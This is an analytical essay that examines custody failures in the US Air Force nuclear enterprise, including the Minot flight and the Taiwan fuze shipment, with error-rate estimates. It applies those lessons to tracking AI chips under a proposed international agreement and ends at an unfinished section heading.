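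Quality inspectors at Minot's bomb wing recorded 22 major issues in January 2008, 34 in February and 46 in March. The increase may simply mean that people were looking harder, which would be a good sign. But the monthly reports gave no causes or specific corrective actions for any of the issues. Donald saw this pattern across the nuclear force. At Malmstrom in 2006, for example, inspectors found that technicians were not following procedure, and the wing responded that "a simple reminder" was enough.

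Donald's findings conflict with the Board's view, a few months earlier, that the missile force had stayed tightly focused on its mission. His findings are more reliable on the control of parts, because his team opened drawers and compared tags with contents, while the Board relied mainly on interviews and documents. The Board may still have been right about the missile crews' readiness to carry out their mission, since crews can be ready even when a base manages its spare parts poorly.

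### Did the repairs hold?

Several Air Force units failed inspections over the next two years. Minot's bomb wing failed one in May 2008, mainly because of lapses by its security forces. The missile wings at Malmstrom and F. E. Warren failed later that year, and a munitions unit at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico failed in November 2009.

These results could mean that the units were still weak, or that inspectors had become stricter after missing so much before 2007. Passing an inspection had never proved much about custody. The Board had found that inspectors failed to notice the shortcuts at the bomber bases, and that a readiness inspection sometimes required a wing to prepare only one aircraft.

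The biggest structural repair came in 2009, when the Air Force created Global Strike Command and put the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles back under one headquarters. Two years later the Defense Science Board reported that almost everyone in the nuclear units had welcomed the new command. It judged the risk of another unauthorised transfer to be "near zero" as long as leaders paid attention and gave clear direction. This is encouraging, but it is the judgement of experienced visitors rather than a measured error rate, and leaders had not met that condition in the 1990s.

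The Board was more cautious about missile parts. The Air Force had consolidated its nuclear-related parts and adapted a Defense Logistics Agency data system to track them. The Board said leaders could have confidence in the accounting for parts that staff had identified as nuclear-related, but should not assume it was flawless. That confidence does not extend to errors like the one in Taiwan, because a part labeled as a battery would not have been identified as nuclear-related.

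#### Too much inspection

By 2011 the Board thought the Air Force was inspecting its nuclear units too much. In 2009 Minot had only 65 days, including weekends and holidays, without an inspection, exercise, official visit or other special effort. At least 39 of that year's 104 weekend days therefore included some such activity.

In Europe, 80 or 90 inspectors might inspect a unit of fewer than 150 people. Eight or ten of them might watch two technicians do one job. At one inspection, nine inspectors went through the personnel reliability records of a unit with 142 people in the programme.

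The inspections took up scarce experts' time. Nearly 48% of the senior sergeants in nuclear weapons maintenance worked at higher headquarters, where they wrote policy for the rest or inspected them. Units told the Board that they had no time to fix the faults found in one inspection before preparing for the next. Several commanders thought that headquarters staff had come to use preliminary visits to protect themselves from the embarrassment of a failed inspection, which would be understandable after the dismissals of 2008.

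Technicians also became reluctant to rely on their own judgement. Between May and August 2010, one missile maintenance squadron stopped work 55 times over nicks, scratches and other small defects that its manuals did not cover, and asked engineers in Utah for a decision. The engineers found the part serviceable in 52 cases. A crew lost about a day to each referral. But the other three cases suggest the caution was not pointless, and the better remedy was to improve the manuals, which the Air Force had begun to do.

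The reforms had created a new split in responsibility by putting the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, a support organisation, in charge of storing and maintaining weapons at the bomber and missile bases. Wing commanders were therefore no longer accountable for the weapons their mission depended on. The Board found no open conflict between the two chains of command but recommended returning this work to the wings.

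Spencer and colleagues wrote in 2012 that most officers in key nuclear posts had still not read the original investigation reports.

#### The 2014 reviews and after

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom had cheated on their proficiency tests, and nearly a hundred were eventually implicated. The officers could pass with 90%, but commanders treated anything less than a perfect score as a mark against them. This pressure led officers to fake their results, whereas the crews at Minot had neglected a check that nobody seemed to care about.

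Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered an internal and an external review. Larry Welch, who had led the Board's inquiry into Minot, ran the external one with John Harvey, a retired admiral. The reviewers found a force worn down by micromanagement, constant inspection, staff shortages and old equipment. Crews at the three missile bases shared a single tool kit for attaching warheads, which they sent to one another by Federal Express. Hagel promised more money and people, and in 2015 Global Strike Command got a four-star commander, as most other major commands already had.

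Since then the main public evidence has come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2017 and 2021 it credited the Pentagon with progress on the 2014 recommendations, but both times it found weaknesses in how officials monitored the unfinished work. In 2025 it reported that delays to the Minuteman III's replacement could keep the old missile in service until 2050, prolonging the problem of ageing equipment.

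These audits cover management and maintenance, so they are only indirect evidence about custody. They do not test whether a crew doing a dull job still looks inside a missile it believes to be harmless. Nobody can repeat the Minot job to find out, because the Air Force had retired the AGM-129 by 2012.

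## How often do custody systems like these fail?

Nobody outside the Pentagon can give a reliable failure rate, because neither the number of weapons and parts the Air Force moved nor the number of moves that went wrong is public. The evidence supports only a rough judgement that losing track of a complete warhead was probably very rare, but that the records for missile parts were often wrong and auditors kept finding the same faults in them.

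### One known incident in each system

A failure rate that combines the two incidents doesn't describe any real system, because the Air Force controlled its warheads and its fuzes separately. Dividing the two incidents by the thirteen months between them gives nearly two failures a year, but that period begins with one incident and ends with the other, so choosing it guarantees that both are counted.

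Each system had one known incident. Statisticians often model rare, unrelated events with the Poisson distribution. If a system produces m incidents on average over some period, the chance of none is e^−m and the chance of exactly one is m × e^−m. With one observed incident, the 95% interval for m is about 0.03 to 5.6.

The range leaves out failure rates that would make the actual record very unlikely. At the bottom of the range, the chance of seeing at least one incident would be 2.5%, and at the top, the chance of seeing one or none would also be 2.5%. The top is about 220 times the bottom, so one incident could come from a system that fails once in forty such periods, or from one that usually fails five or six times in a single period and was lucky in this one.

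Calculating an error rate per movement requires the number of movements. If Minot's crews had moved pylons 1,000 times (an invented figure), the rate could be anywhere from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. With 10,000 movements, it would be between 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800.

Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty. People study these two systems because they failed, so the low end is unreliable. If 100 custody systems would each produce 0.01 incidents on average, about one of them would have an incident, and investigators would write reports about that one. An analyst who applied the formula to it would get the same range of 0.03 to 5.6, which doesn't include the true value of 0.01.

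The high end is unreliable because it counts only detected errors. If a crew at Minot had towed the wrong pylon and it had been inert, the flight would have gone ahead and perhaps nobody would have recorded a mistake. The fifth fuze assembly was found only because people were searching after the discovery in Taiwan. If one incident in five is detected, the true average is five times the average calculated from known incidents.

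It is unclear what counts as one incident in the Taiwan case. The depot shipped four assemblies in one order, but its underlying mistake was in how it received them, and it made the same mistake with the fifth. Counting the receiving mistakes gives two events and an interval of 0.24 to 7.2. But the formula assumes the events are independent, and these two probably had a common cause.

### The claim of one error in 180,000

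EG&G, the contractor that ran the warehouse at Hill, advertised a rate of one classified shipment error for every 180,000 issue transactions, in which the depot sends out an item from stock. That is below 1 in 100,000, the lowest rate suggested for a single human error in the risk analysts' manual discussed earlier.

Donald found that the contractor had counted only valid discrepancy reports from recipients. But in 2005 the Air Force Audit Agency had found that bases failed to file 61% of required discrepancy reports. The same audit found that depot staff were not opening containers. Donald called the validity and usefulness of the contractor's figure "suspect", but he did not calculate a better one.

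If recipients reported only 39% of the errors they noticed, they noticed about 2.6 times as many as they reported (1/0.39). This rough correction raises the rate from one error in 180,000 to about one in 70,000.

This correction illustrates how much the missing reports could matter, but it is not an estimate of the depot's true error rate. The 61% covers discrepancy reports of all kinds. Bases may have been more careful to report problems with classified parts, which would make the correction too large. Or they may have been reluctant to put a security lapse in writing, which would make it too small. The audit covered Air Force bases, but the depot also had other customers, including foreign ones.

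The correction also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Their number is unknown, but the table below shows how much they could change the result.

| Errors that recipients notice | Noticed errors that they report | Resulting error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 1 in 180,000 |
| All | 39% | 1 in 70,000 |
| Half | 39% | 1 in 35,000 |
| One in ten | 39% | 1 in 7,000 |

Donald's wording also leaves unclear whether the 180,000 transactions the contractor used to calculate its error rate were all classified or included ordinary parts. If they included ordinary parts, the error rate for classified items was higher than advertised. For example, if one transaction in 100 was classified, the advertised figure would mean one error in 1,800 classified transactions.

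The uncensored text also doesn't include the number of errors used to calculate the figure. If there was only one, the Poisson interval runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 7 million, before any correction for missing reports.

The Taiwan shipment shows how this measure could miss a serious error. Taiwan reported a discrepancy, but American officials treated it as a dispute about batteries until March 2008, so the depot had no apparent reason before then to count it as a classified shipment error. The original mistake was also in receiving the assemblies. A measure of outgoing shipments detects that kind of mistake only if someone later orders the mislabelled item.

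The depot was also bad at reporting other people's errors. In July 2005 auditors found that EG&G's staff were not filing discrepancy reports when shipments arrived with faults. The Air Force responded by asking the Defense Logistics Agency to follow the rules. Donald's team found the same failure almost three years later.

### What auditors found

Audits are better evidence than complaints, because auditors look for faults. In May 2007, while the four fuze assemblies were in Taiwan, Air Force auditors checked how Hill accounted for parts of two intercontinental missiles, the Minuteman and the retired Peacekeeper. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspectors Had Concerns*, they sampled 21 lines of components and found that staff had not properly accounted for 20 of them in the maintenance system or any other. Staff had also not done adequate physical counts to compare with the computer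 records. Apparently unaware of the shipment to Taiwan, the auditors warned that these failures could lead to "inadvertent technology transfers".

The auditors found bad records for 20 of the 21 lines they checked. If they chose those lines at random, the true share of badly recorded lines was very probably above 76%, even though the sample was small. But they may have picked lines they already suspected. Each line also covers a type of component, so the result doesn't show how many individual parts had bad records. Most importantly, a part with a bad record may still be on the right shelf, though the records can't confirm that.

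A 2003 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general had found similar problems in the Ogden centre's maintenance shops, which worked on aircraft as well as missiles. The auditors found about $9.5 million of material missing from the shops' records, and about $10.9 million of excess material on shop floors and in storage areas. Most of the centre's stock had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so these sums suggest that the nuclear parts had entered a system that already kept poor records.

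In November 2006 the inspector general reported that staff counting stock at the Defense Logistics Agency's depots did not always open boxes without a factory seal to count the contents. If a box was mislabeled, a count done this way would miss the error. At Malmstrom, Donald found that supply staff had not carried out the twice-yearly inventories required in the weapons storage area. In one case they did the count but did not record it.

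More recent evidence comes from American military aid to Taiwan. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Tracking and Accountability of Presidential Drawdown Equipment* (2024) found that the Pentagon lacked effective accountability controls for the first rapid transfer of equipment there from US stocks. A follow-up by the DoW Inspector General (2026), the same office under the department's new name, found that officials had since taken corrective action on planning and accounting for the shipments. The equipment was not nuclear, and weak controls do not mean that items were lost, but the case shows that the Pentagon still had trouble accounting for military shipments long after the reforms of 2008.

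### What the 2008 inventory found

After the fuzes came back from Taiwan, Gates ordered the Air Force, the Navy and the Defense Logistics Agency to count every nuclear weapon and related item by serial number. This count should have been the best source on how often custody fails, because it did not depend on anyone having complained. The Air Force finished its report on 25 May 2008. The DoD Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations to Improve the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2009) lists it among fourteen reports on the Air Force's nuclear programme, but the Air Force does not appear to have published the totals.

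Some of the inventory report's conclusions did become public. *Reinvigorating the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise*, the U.S. Air Force's October 2008 plan, cites it and other reports for the finding that the supply chain did not effectively manage or control nuclear-related parts. It also says that the Air Force had not sufficiently defined which parts were nuclear-related. Any total of missing parts is therefore uncertain, because it depends on which parts should be counted.

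The only public number comes from the press. In June 2008 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried an AFP account of a Financial Times story about a Pentagon report. Officials familiar with the report said the Air Force could not account for hundreds of sensitive missile components, and one put the number at more than 1,000. A senior official said the report had identified record-keeping problems and that nothing suggested the parts had gone to countries that should not have them.

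Both descriptions could be accurate. A component can be unaccounted for because someone lost it or because someone destroyed it in a test years earlier without recording it. The story did not say whether the report was the inventory or Donald's investigation, which was finished three days earlier.

A thousand unaccounted-for components would probably be a small share of the Air Force's stock. *Air Force demilitarizes big backlog of nuclear weapons-related components* (Cochran, 2009) reports that the Air Force had more than 100,000 excess nuclear-related items, not counting the parts it still needed. On those figures, fewer than about 1 item in 100 was unaccounted for. The comparison is very rough because the two counts may cover different kinds of parts.

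Incomplete records kept Donald from establishing an exact total for the Mk-12 forward section, and they also ruled out a reliable count of missing parts. The number missing equals the number made minus those used up, scrapped or in stock, and none of these figures was certain. Good counting in 2008 could not make up for records missing from earlier decades. If there had been 1,000 assemblies, a 1% error in the number made would have changed the answer by ten, twice the five assemblies known to have gone astray.

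Later inventories had a better chance of giving a clear answer because a 2008 Department of Defense memorandum required staff to account for every nuclear-related item by serial number. But this could help only with items that staff had already identified correctly.

### Why good inspection results proved little

Quality inspectors at the missile workshop at Hill recorded no faults in the control of parts during 2007. In early 2008, Donald's team found many faults in the same work and storage areas. Some of these had probably existed in 2007, since a 2005 review had already called the control of parts there a "significant concern".

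Part of the explanation is that inspectors had not done all their inspections. One squadron completed only 36% of its scheduled core inspections in the year to February 2008. The monthly report gave the results of completed inspections but not the number missed, so managers could easily have mistaken missing inspections for a lack of faults. The checklist for these inspections also left out the inventory rules.

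At F. E. Warren, staff entered a fault in the self-inspection database only if they had not corrected it within five days, so a fault that recurred every week would not have appeared if they fixed it within that time. Over three years, the maintenance group made four entries and the supply squadron made seven.

Formal inspections of nuclear units gave no better warning. A nuclear surety inspection tests whether a unit follows the rules for keeping its weapons safe and secure. The Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management's *Phase I*, the first report by Schlesinger's group, shows that units passed 364 of 440 inspections, or about 83%, from 1988 to mid-2008. In fiscal year 2003, they passed only five of ten. They passed all eighteen in fiscal years 2006 and 2007, when the Taiwan shipment and the Minot flight took place.

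If units normally pass 83% of the time, eighteen passes in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. This figure slightly overstates how unusual the run was, because any perfect run in a twenty-year record would have attracted attention. Still, either the units had improved or the inspectors had become more lenient, and the two incidents make the second explanation more likely. The task force also thought the pattern of results pointed to a fault in the inspection system.

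The labels inspectors used could also hide problems. Donald found that Air Combat Command's two most recent surety inspection reports, from 2004 and 2006, listed no minor deficiencies, although the rules required inspectors to record them. Inspectors had instead listed "Recommended Improvement Areas", and Minot's bomb wing could not show that it had acted on any. One of these was a failure to carry out mandatory monthly staff evaluations. Air Force witnesses later told the Senate that earlier inspections had given no sign of the problem that led to the flight.

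The Washington Times (2009) reported that more units failed inspections after the flight, including Minot's missile wing in January 2008. Pass rates alone would suggest that the nuclear force was most reliable in 2007 and got worse after the reforms began.

Donald wrote that the probability of a serious problem is directly proportional to the number of small deficiencies an organisation leaves uncorrected. If so, analysts could judge risk from hundreds of small faults instead of waiting for rare disasters. The general idea is plausible, and he cites the investigations of the two space shuttle disasters in support. But he offers no data to show that the relationship is proportional, and his own findings at Hill show that the number of recorded faults depends heavily on who is inspecting.

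### The case that the system was very reliable

Even so, custody of complete weapons was arguably very reliable. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force failure to maintain nuclear weapons accountability* (2008) quotes the Washington Post, which described the Minot flight as the first known flight in nearly 40 years by a nuclear-armed bomber over the United States without special high-level authorisation. The airmen at Barksdale also found the warheads on the day they arrived.

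Even the corrected figure of one shipment error in 70,000 would be respectable for a warehouse where people handle boxes by hand. The auditors who found bad records were mostly looking at parts, which the Air Force had deliberately moved out of its special nuclear controls, so it would be unfair to assume that warheads were as poorly controlled.

Forty years without this mistake is evidence of a low error rate, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many chances crews had to make it. If a system completes n movements without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 divided by n. To show that errors happen less than once in 100,000 movements, the Air Force would need about 300,000 consecutive movements without one. It had regarded bomber weapons as moving only on base, so flights that could carry live missiles by mistake may have been rare. A few hundred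 flights without an error would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 100.

A good record also does not show what kept the system safe. If someone sends the wrong pylon once in 1,000 jobs and the checks catch nine out of ten of these errors, a live weapon leaves by mistake once in 10,000 jobs. The rate is the same if someone sends the wrong pylon once in 10,000 jobs and the checks catch nothing. The two systems would have equally good records for years, but if scheduling became more careless or the work more complicated, the second would catch none of the extra errors.

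The spot checks and the crews' confusion about what verifying a payload meant fit the second system. The Barksdale discovery shows that the checks had some value, but part of the long record without known failures probably came from schedulers rarely sending the wrong pylon, rather than from crews catching the mistake.

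## Which of these errors would AI chip shipments repeat?

AI chip shipments would probably repeat most of them. If governments agreed to consolidate AI accelerators, owners and carriers would move large numbers of similar-looking units and identify them mostly by labels, schedules and stock records, as the Air Force did. The most likely errors are mistakes about what a unit contains, because accelerators travel inside other equipment and people count them in several ways. A stray chip would be far less dangerous than a stray warhead, though, because nobody can train an advanced AI system on one chip in a reasonable time.

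### What would move, and why

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, and has drafted an agreement to halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives the full text with a commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would check that members complied. The inspectors would mainly track chips, because developers need thousands of specialised chips to train the most capable models.

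Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to sit in a monitored facility. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps this limit and compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. In July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published a newer version of the paper under the same title, with the same plan to track chips and verify their use.

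Most chips would stay where they are. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to keep operating in place under monitoring, while owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move them to larger sites. Five companies already owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that 86 sites hold 44% of it.

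The trucks would therefore mostly go to universities, start-ups and smaller firms. These owners probably keep less careful inventories than the big cloud companies, so the chips shipped are likely to be the ones with the worst records.

The draft has several rules on transport and records.

- Within 120 days, each government gives the inspectorate a register of its clusters, with the location, type and quantity of the chips. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
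- Governments give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and wait for approval. Inspectors may watch the transfer.
- For international transfers, sender and receiver agree the route, custody and receipt with the inspectorate.
- Everyone treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until the inspectorate has certified their destruction.
- Inspectors track new chips from the factory until someone installs them in a declared facility.

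These rules cover who must know about a transfer more fully than what anyone must inspect. The inspectorate "may require" chain-of-custody records but does not have to. The register includes serial numbers only "where available", and the article on consolidation has no rule on what a receiver must inspect before accepting a delivery. Scher and colleagues leave many technical details to annexes that negotiators would still have to write.

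The timetable could also encourage shortcuts. The 120-day deadline applies to every covered cluster, but in an appendix Scher and colleagues expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents to take up to two years. Officials who cannot visit every lab in time may fill in the register from purchase records, which would not show whether the chips are still there.

### How many chips there are

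By early 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. In July the New York Times, as quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, put the number of AI chips in data centres at about 20 million, citing Epoch AI. The second figure counts chips whatever their computing power, which can range from less than one H100 for an older chip to several for a newer one.

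Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 Google-designed accelerators. If production continued near this rate under an agreement, inspectors would have to track far more deliveries of new chips than relocations of old ones. The draft would let the coalition cap production, which could considerably reduce the number of new chips.

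These are rough outside estimates. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the totals don't subtract chips that owners have retired. Makers' sales records would give a much better count of the chips produced. But few owners may have recorded which chips they scrapped before any agreement existed, so a count of missing chips would have the same problem as the Air Force's count of its Mk-12 forward sections.

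### How accelerators travel

An accelerator spends most of its life inside something else. The table shows the usual levels for a common type of H100 system.

| Level | What it is | Accelerators | Usual identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module | One accelerator and its memory on a small board | 1 | Maker's serial number, often also readable by software |
| Baseboard | A larger board that connects the modules | 8 | Its own part and serial numbers |
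| Server | A case with the baseboard, ordinary processors and power supplies | 8 | Server maker's serial number, often the owner's asset tag |
| Rack | A cabinet of servers and network equipment | 32 with four servers | A rack number from the owner or the firm that assembled it |

Other designs differ. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 packs 72 accelerators into one rack.

Many companies handle a module before it reaches a data centre. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced processors. Factories then package them with memory, test them and mount them on modules, and companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo build the modules into servers. An integrator may assemble a whole rack before a carrier delivers it. Staff at each stage tend to record the unit they handle, so a carrier's paperwork may list one crate while the server maker's lists eight modules.

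A technician may return a single module, a baseboard or a whole server to the maker for repair, depending on the design and the service contract. The maker may then send back a replacement with a different serial number.

Repairs could become the most common reason for transfers once consolidation was over. If 5% of the modules at a site with 100,000 failed each year (an invented rate), staff would remove about 5,000 a year, or almost 100 a week. Read literally, the draft's notice rule covers these returns too, so about 190 broken modules would be boxed up at any time, waiting for the 14-day notice period to end. Staff would be under pressure to ship first and send the notice afterwards, and procedural drift tends to start this way.

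### Errors in the plan and the count

The judgements of likelihood below are inferences from how people build and move this equipment, not measured error rates.

#### A changed plan that misses the work order

At Minot someone replaced one pylon with another, but the slides still listed the old number. A data centre would have many chances to make the same mistake, because equipment breaks and gets replaced between the government filing its notice and the truck arriving.

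If 1 module in 1,000 fails in a given fortnight (again an invented figure), a shipment of 1,000 modules has a 63% chance of at least one failure during the notice period. For a single rack of 32, the chance is about 3%. So the modules in a large transfer would often differ slightly from those on the approved list.

This error is very likely. It would usually do the owner no harm, because the equipment is equivalent either way, so people would have less reason to correct it. According to the register, though, one server would be missing and another would be in the wrong place. If correcting an approved notice restarted the 14 days, staff would have another reason not to correct the error.

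#### Full and empty units that look alike

A cruise missile with a warhead looked the same from outside as one with an inert payload. Similarly, a server with its accelerators removed looks much like a full one when bolted into a rack with the lid on. Even with the lid off, large heat sinks cover the modules, and technicians may fit blank pieces in empty positions to direct the cooling air.

New servers are unlikely to leave the factory empty, because the maker normally tests them and the customer pays for working accelerators. The risk is much higher for used equipment, especially at a small lab that has moved modules between servers to keep some of them running. It would be a mistake to assume that every server there holds eight accelerators.

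#### An assembly or its parts?

Donald's team found full containers at Hill marked as empty ones, and missile kits that receiving clerks could not reliably tell from their components.

With accelerators, "ten units" could mean ten modules, ten servers with 80 modules in total, or ten NVL72 racks with 720. Even careful documents use these terms loosely, in ways an engineer would understand but a customs clerk might not. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as integrated circuits, but define the H100-equivalent by the H100 SXM accelerator, which is a module. They also call the NVL72 a server, although it fills a rack.

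Some products don't fit into one category. A GH200, for example, combines an accelerator with an ordinary processor in one module, so a clerk has to know whether to enter one item or two. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* includes GH200s with H100s and H200s in its count of 460,904 accelerators deployed in the systems it tracks.

Counting containers instead of the chips inside them is probably the error that AI chip shipments are most likely to repeat. Large miscounts would be found quickly, because an invoice for ten racks is much larger than one for ten modules, but small ones could last for years. For example, if a clerk enters eight accelerators for every server, a server with seven will be listed as having eight in every later report.

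Small miscounts matter most near the draft's limit. Two eight-module servers hold exactly 16 H100s, so a lab may keep them without monitoring. If one module fails and the replacement arrives before the broken one leaves, the lab has 17, because broken chips still count, and for a few days it would unknowingly be running an undeclared cluster.

### Errors on the box

#### A label trusted over the contents

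Staff relied on what was written on the containers for Taiwan and did not open them. According to a Pentagon timeline reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F.E.Warren's Role In Errant Taiwan Shipment*, the four containers left F. E. Warren with an inaccurate description on the outside. The receiving clerk at Hill marked them as batteries on 30 March 2005, two days after F. E. Warren sent them.

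People who receive accelerators would almost certainly rely on labels too, and for better reasons. Opening a sealed package can expose a module to damage from dust or static electricity, and may cause warranty problems. Scanning a barcode takes seconds, and when thousands of boxes arrive, the scan may be the only check anyone makes.

It is harder to judge how often the label would be wrong. A maker that prints labels automatically as it packs each module probably gets very few wrong, while a university technician who packs up an old cluster in an afternoon will make more mistakes.

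If carriers moved a million modules, each as a separate shipment, about 6 to 140 shipments would go wrong at the error rates worked out earlier for the Hill depot (1 in 180,000 to 1 in 7,000). Those rates may not apply to a commercial warehouse, but even a very good system would make some errors at this volume.

#### Old markings on reused packaging

Like the forward section's reused containers, other equipment had misleading markings. At Minot, Donald found that the package of a newly unpacked chaff dispenser, a device that confuses radar, had a Minot tag on the outside and a Hill tag on the inside. He also found a hoisting adapter with the wrong serial number on a piece of tape.

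This error is likely during consolidation and repairs, and unlikely for new equipment. An owner who has thrown away the original crates will use any container that fits. A repair centre may send a replacement module in the box that the last broken one came in. Used servers can still carry a previous owner's asset tags, and a clerk might scan the wrong tag.

Recent military aid suggests that hurried transfers make packaging worse. CBS News' *U.S. delivered "wet and moldy body armor" to Taiwan, Pentagon watchdog says* reports that some of the 2.7 million rounds of ammunition sent to Taiwan came "in a mix of original, loose, and incorrect packaging". Ammunition has little in common with AI chips, but in both cases people have to pack old stock quickly for a new holder.

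### Errors after delivery

#### A receipt that nobody chases

F. E. Warren never followed up when Hill failed to return a signed receipt for the four assemblies. This error seems fairly unlikely with complete racks of accelerators, because someone would normally notice if such an expensive shipment did not arrive. At 2025 prices, an H100 cost around $31,000, so the chips alone in a rack of 32 were worth about a million dollars.

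Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might buy broken modules at a reduced price so that inspectors can certify their destruction. Once an owner has been paid, it has little reason to check that the module arrived, and the buyer may not know exactly how many to expect.

Delays would also make a loss hard to notice. Epoch AI notes that delivered chips can take additional time to come online, so a box that nobody has unpacked would not necessarily raise concern. The register might not reveal a loss for up to 90 days, though this is much shorter than the three years the Air Force took to notice that its fuzes were missing.

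#### A complaint left unanswered

For fourteen months, American officials treated Taiwan's complaint as a dispute about batteries. Similarly, a data centre that receives the wrong module would most likely contact the seller's support desk, which could send the right one, refund the difference and close the case without finding out where the missing module went.

Commercial service makes this error more likely in one respect, because a customer who quickly gets a replacement stops complaining. Taiwan kept complaining partly because it never got its batteries.

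The draft has a procedure for disputes between governments, and according to MIRI, a state would have five days to respond to an inquiry. But someone must first recognise that a wrong delivery is a matter for the inspectorate. A five-day deadline would not have helped in 2007 if officials had spent those days treating the delivery as a problem with a battery order.

#### Disposal before identification

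The Defense Logistics Agency authorised disposal of the Taiwan shipment before anyone had established what it was. Data centres routinely scrap old equipment, so without special rules they would very likely make the same mistake with accelerators. The draft addresses this by requiring oversight and a certificate whenever a chip is destroyed.

The remaining risk is that the certificate describes the wrong objects. Donald's team photographed defective and serviceable material stored together at Hill's missile workshop. If a repair shop stored accelerators this way, a working module could end up in the crate for the shredder while the broken one stayed on the shelf. An inspector who certified the crate by counting modules would not notice that the serial numbers were wrong, because the total would be correct.

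Disposal errors are worse than most because nobody can inspect the module afterwards. A mislabelled module still exists and can be looked for, but once a module has been shredded, the certificate of destruction is the only evidence that it wasn't lost.

### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is how much one error matters. The Air Force could not tolerate losing a single warhead. Scher and colleagues set the limit for training an AI model at 10^24 arithmetic operations and calculate how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach it.

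| H100s | Time to reach the training limit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |
| 1 | 32 years |

An agreement could therefore survive small, steady losses of modules, provided the lost modules were scattered. Losing 1 in 10,000 of the world's roughly 20 million chips would mean 2,000 missing chips. Those chips could reach the limit in about six days if they were all in one building, but chips lost by accident do not end up in one building. The greater danger of honest errors may be that they make deliberate smuggling harder to detect.

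Accelerators are also easy to substitute for one another. If a warehouse sends the wrong H100, the customer may never notice, because it works as well as the right one. Taiwan found the error in its shipment because it could not use a missile nose cone in a helicopter. Fewer recipients of accelerators would have a reason to complain, so the records could become wrong without causing anyone trouble.

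Because accelerators are commercial goods, their owners pay for them, insure them and earn money from them. This gives owners a reason to keep track of them that no one at Hill had for a mislabelled battery. But owners also sell accelerators, lend them to other departments and take them apart for spares, which makes them harder to track. A warhead has few holders in its lifetime, and all of them work for the government.

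Warheads contain radioactive material, which instruments can in principle detect through a casing. AI chips emit no comparable signal when switched off, so hidden chips would be harder to find. This difference matters less for ordinary mistakes. Radiation detectors would not have caught the fuzes sent to Taiwan, which had no nuclear material, and the crews at Minot could have identified the warheads with a flashlight.

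When a server has power, its software can usually list the accelerator modules inside and read their serial numbers or other identifiers. The Air Force had nothing like this for its missiles. If the register lists eight modules and the software detects only seven, staff can spot the discrepancy without opening the server.

Scher and colleagues warn that current chips lack firmware for tracking their location, and that their security probably would not withstand a determined state. Weak security matters much less for honest mistakes, because nobody is trying to fake a chip's location. The more serious problem is that the method needs power, so it does not work for a module in a box or on a truck. It may also not work for a broken module, which is the kind most likely to be travelling alone.

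Chips may also be without power at the monitored facility. The draft requires them to stay off whenever inspectors cannot yet verify how they are being used. In the first months of an agreement, when clusters were arriving fastest, many racks might be off and unable to report their contents.

### A rack that was complete on paper

Suppose a university lab has one rack with four servers and 32 modules. The lab is over the limit and has to move the rack to a monitored facility. Three modules in one server fail before the move.

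| Day | What happens | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lab registers the rack and the government gives notice of the move | 32 modules at the lab |
| 6 | A technician removes three broken modules and posts them to the maker | A repair ticket for three modules, but no change to the inventory, which lists racks |
| 15 | Movers collect the rack, and a clerk scans its tag | The tag matches the notice |
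| 16 | The monitored facility scans the tag and signs for the rack | 32 modules at the facility |
| 25 | The maker posts three replacements to the address on the repair ticket | Nothing new in the register |

The lab treated the repair as a warranty matter, so nobody gave notice of it. The replacements went to the old address, where someone put the box on a shelf.

The register now lists 32 modules, all at the monitored facility. There are actually 35, since broken modules still count: 29 at the facility, three broken ones at the maker's repair centre and three new ones at the lab. Nobody was especially careless. The technician filled in a ticket, the clerk scanned the right tag, and the facility received the rack it expected.

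Comparing the register with the notice or the rack tag would never reveal the missing modules, because all three are based on the lab's first count. An inspector who opened one of the four servers at random would have a 1 in 4 chance of choosing the one with the gaps. Switching on the rack, if the rules allowed it, would normally show immediately that it held 29 modules.

Someone who found the gaps would need the repair ticket to explain them. If the lab had closed, or the technician had left and nobody knew the ticket existed, three modules removed for repair would look the same as three stolen ones.

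## How could inspectors tell a mistake from cheating?

Inspectors usually couldn't tell a mistake from cheating by looking at a single wrong record. A mislabeled box looks the same whether a clerk mislabeled it by accident or a smuggler did it on purpose. Inspectors would have a much better chance if they traced every missing chip by serial number, because most honest mistakes leave the chip where someone can find it.

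In arms control, diversion means secretly taking controlled items for a forbidden use. Under an agreement on AI chips, honest errors would sometimes look like diversion, and a false alarm could lead one government to wrongly accuse another. Errors would also help a government that was cheating, because inspectors who had already traced a hundred missing chips to careless clerks would probably believe the same explanation the next time.

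### How the Taiwan shipment looked from Beijing

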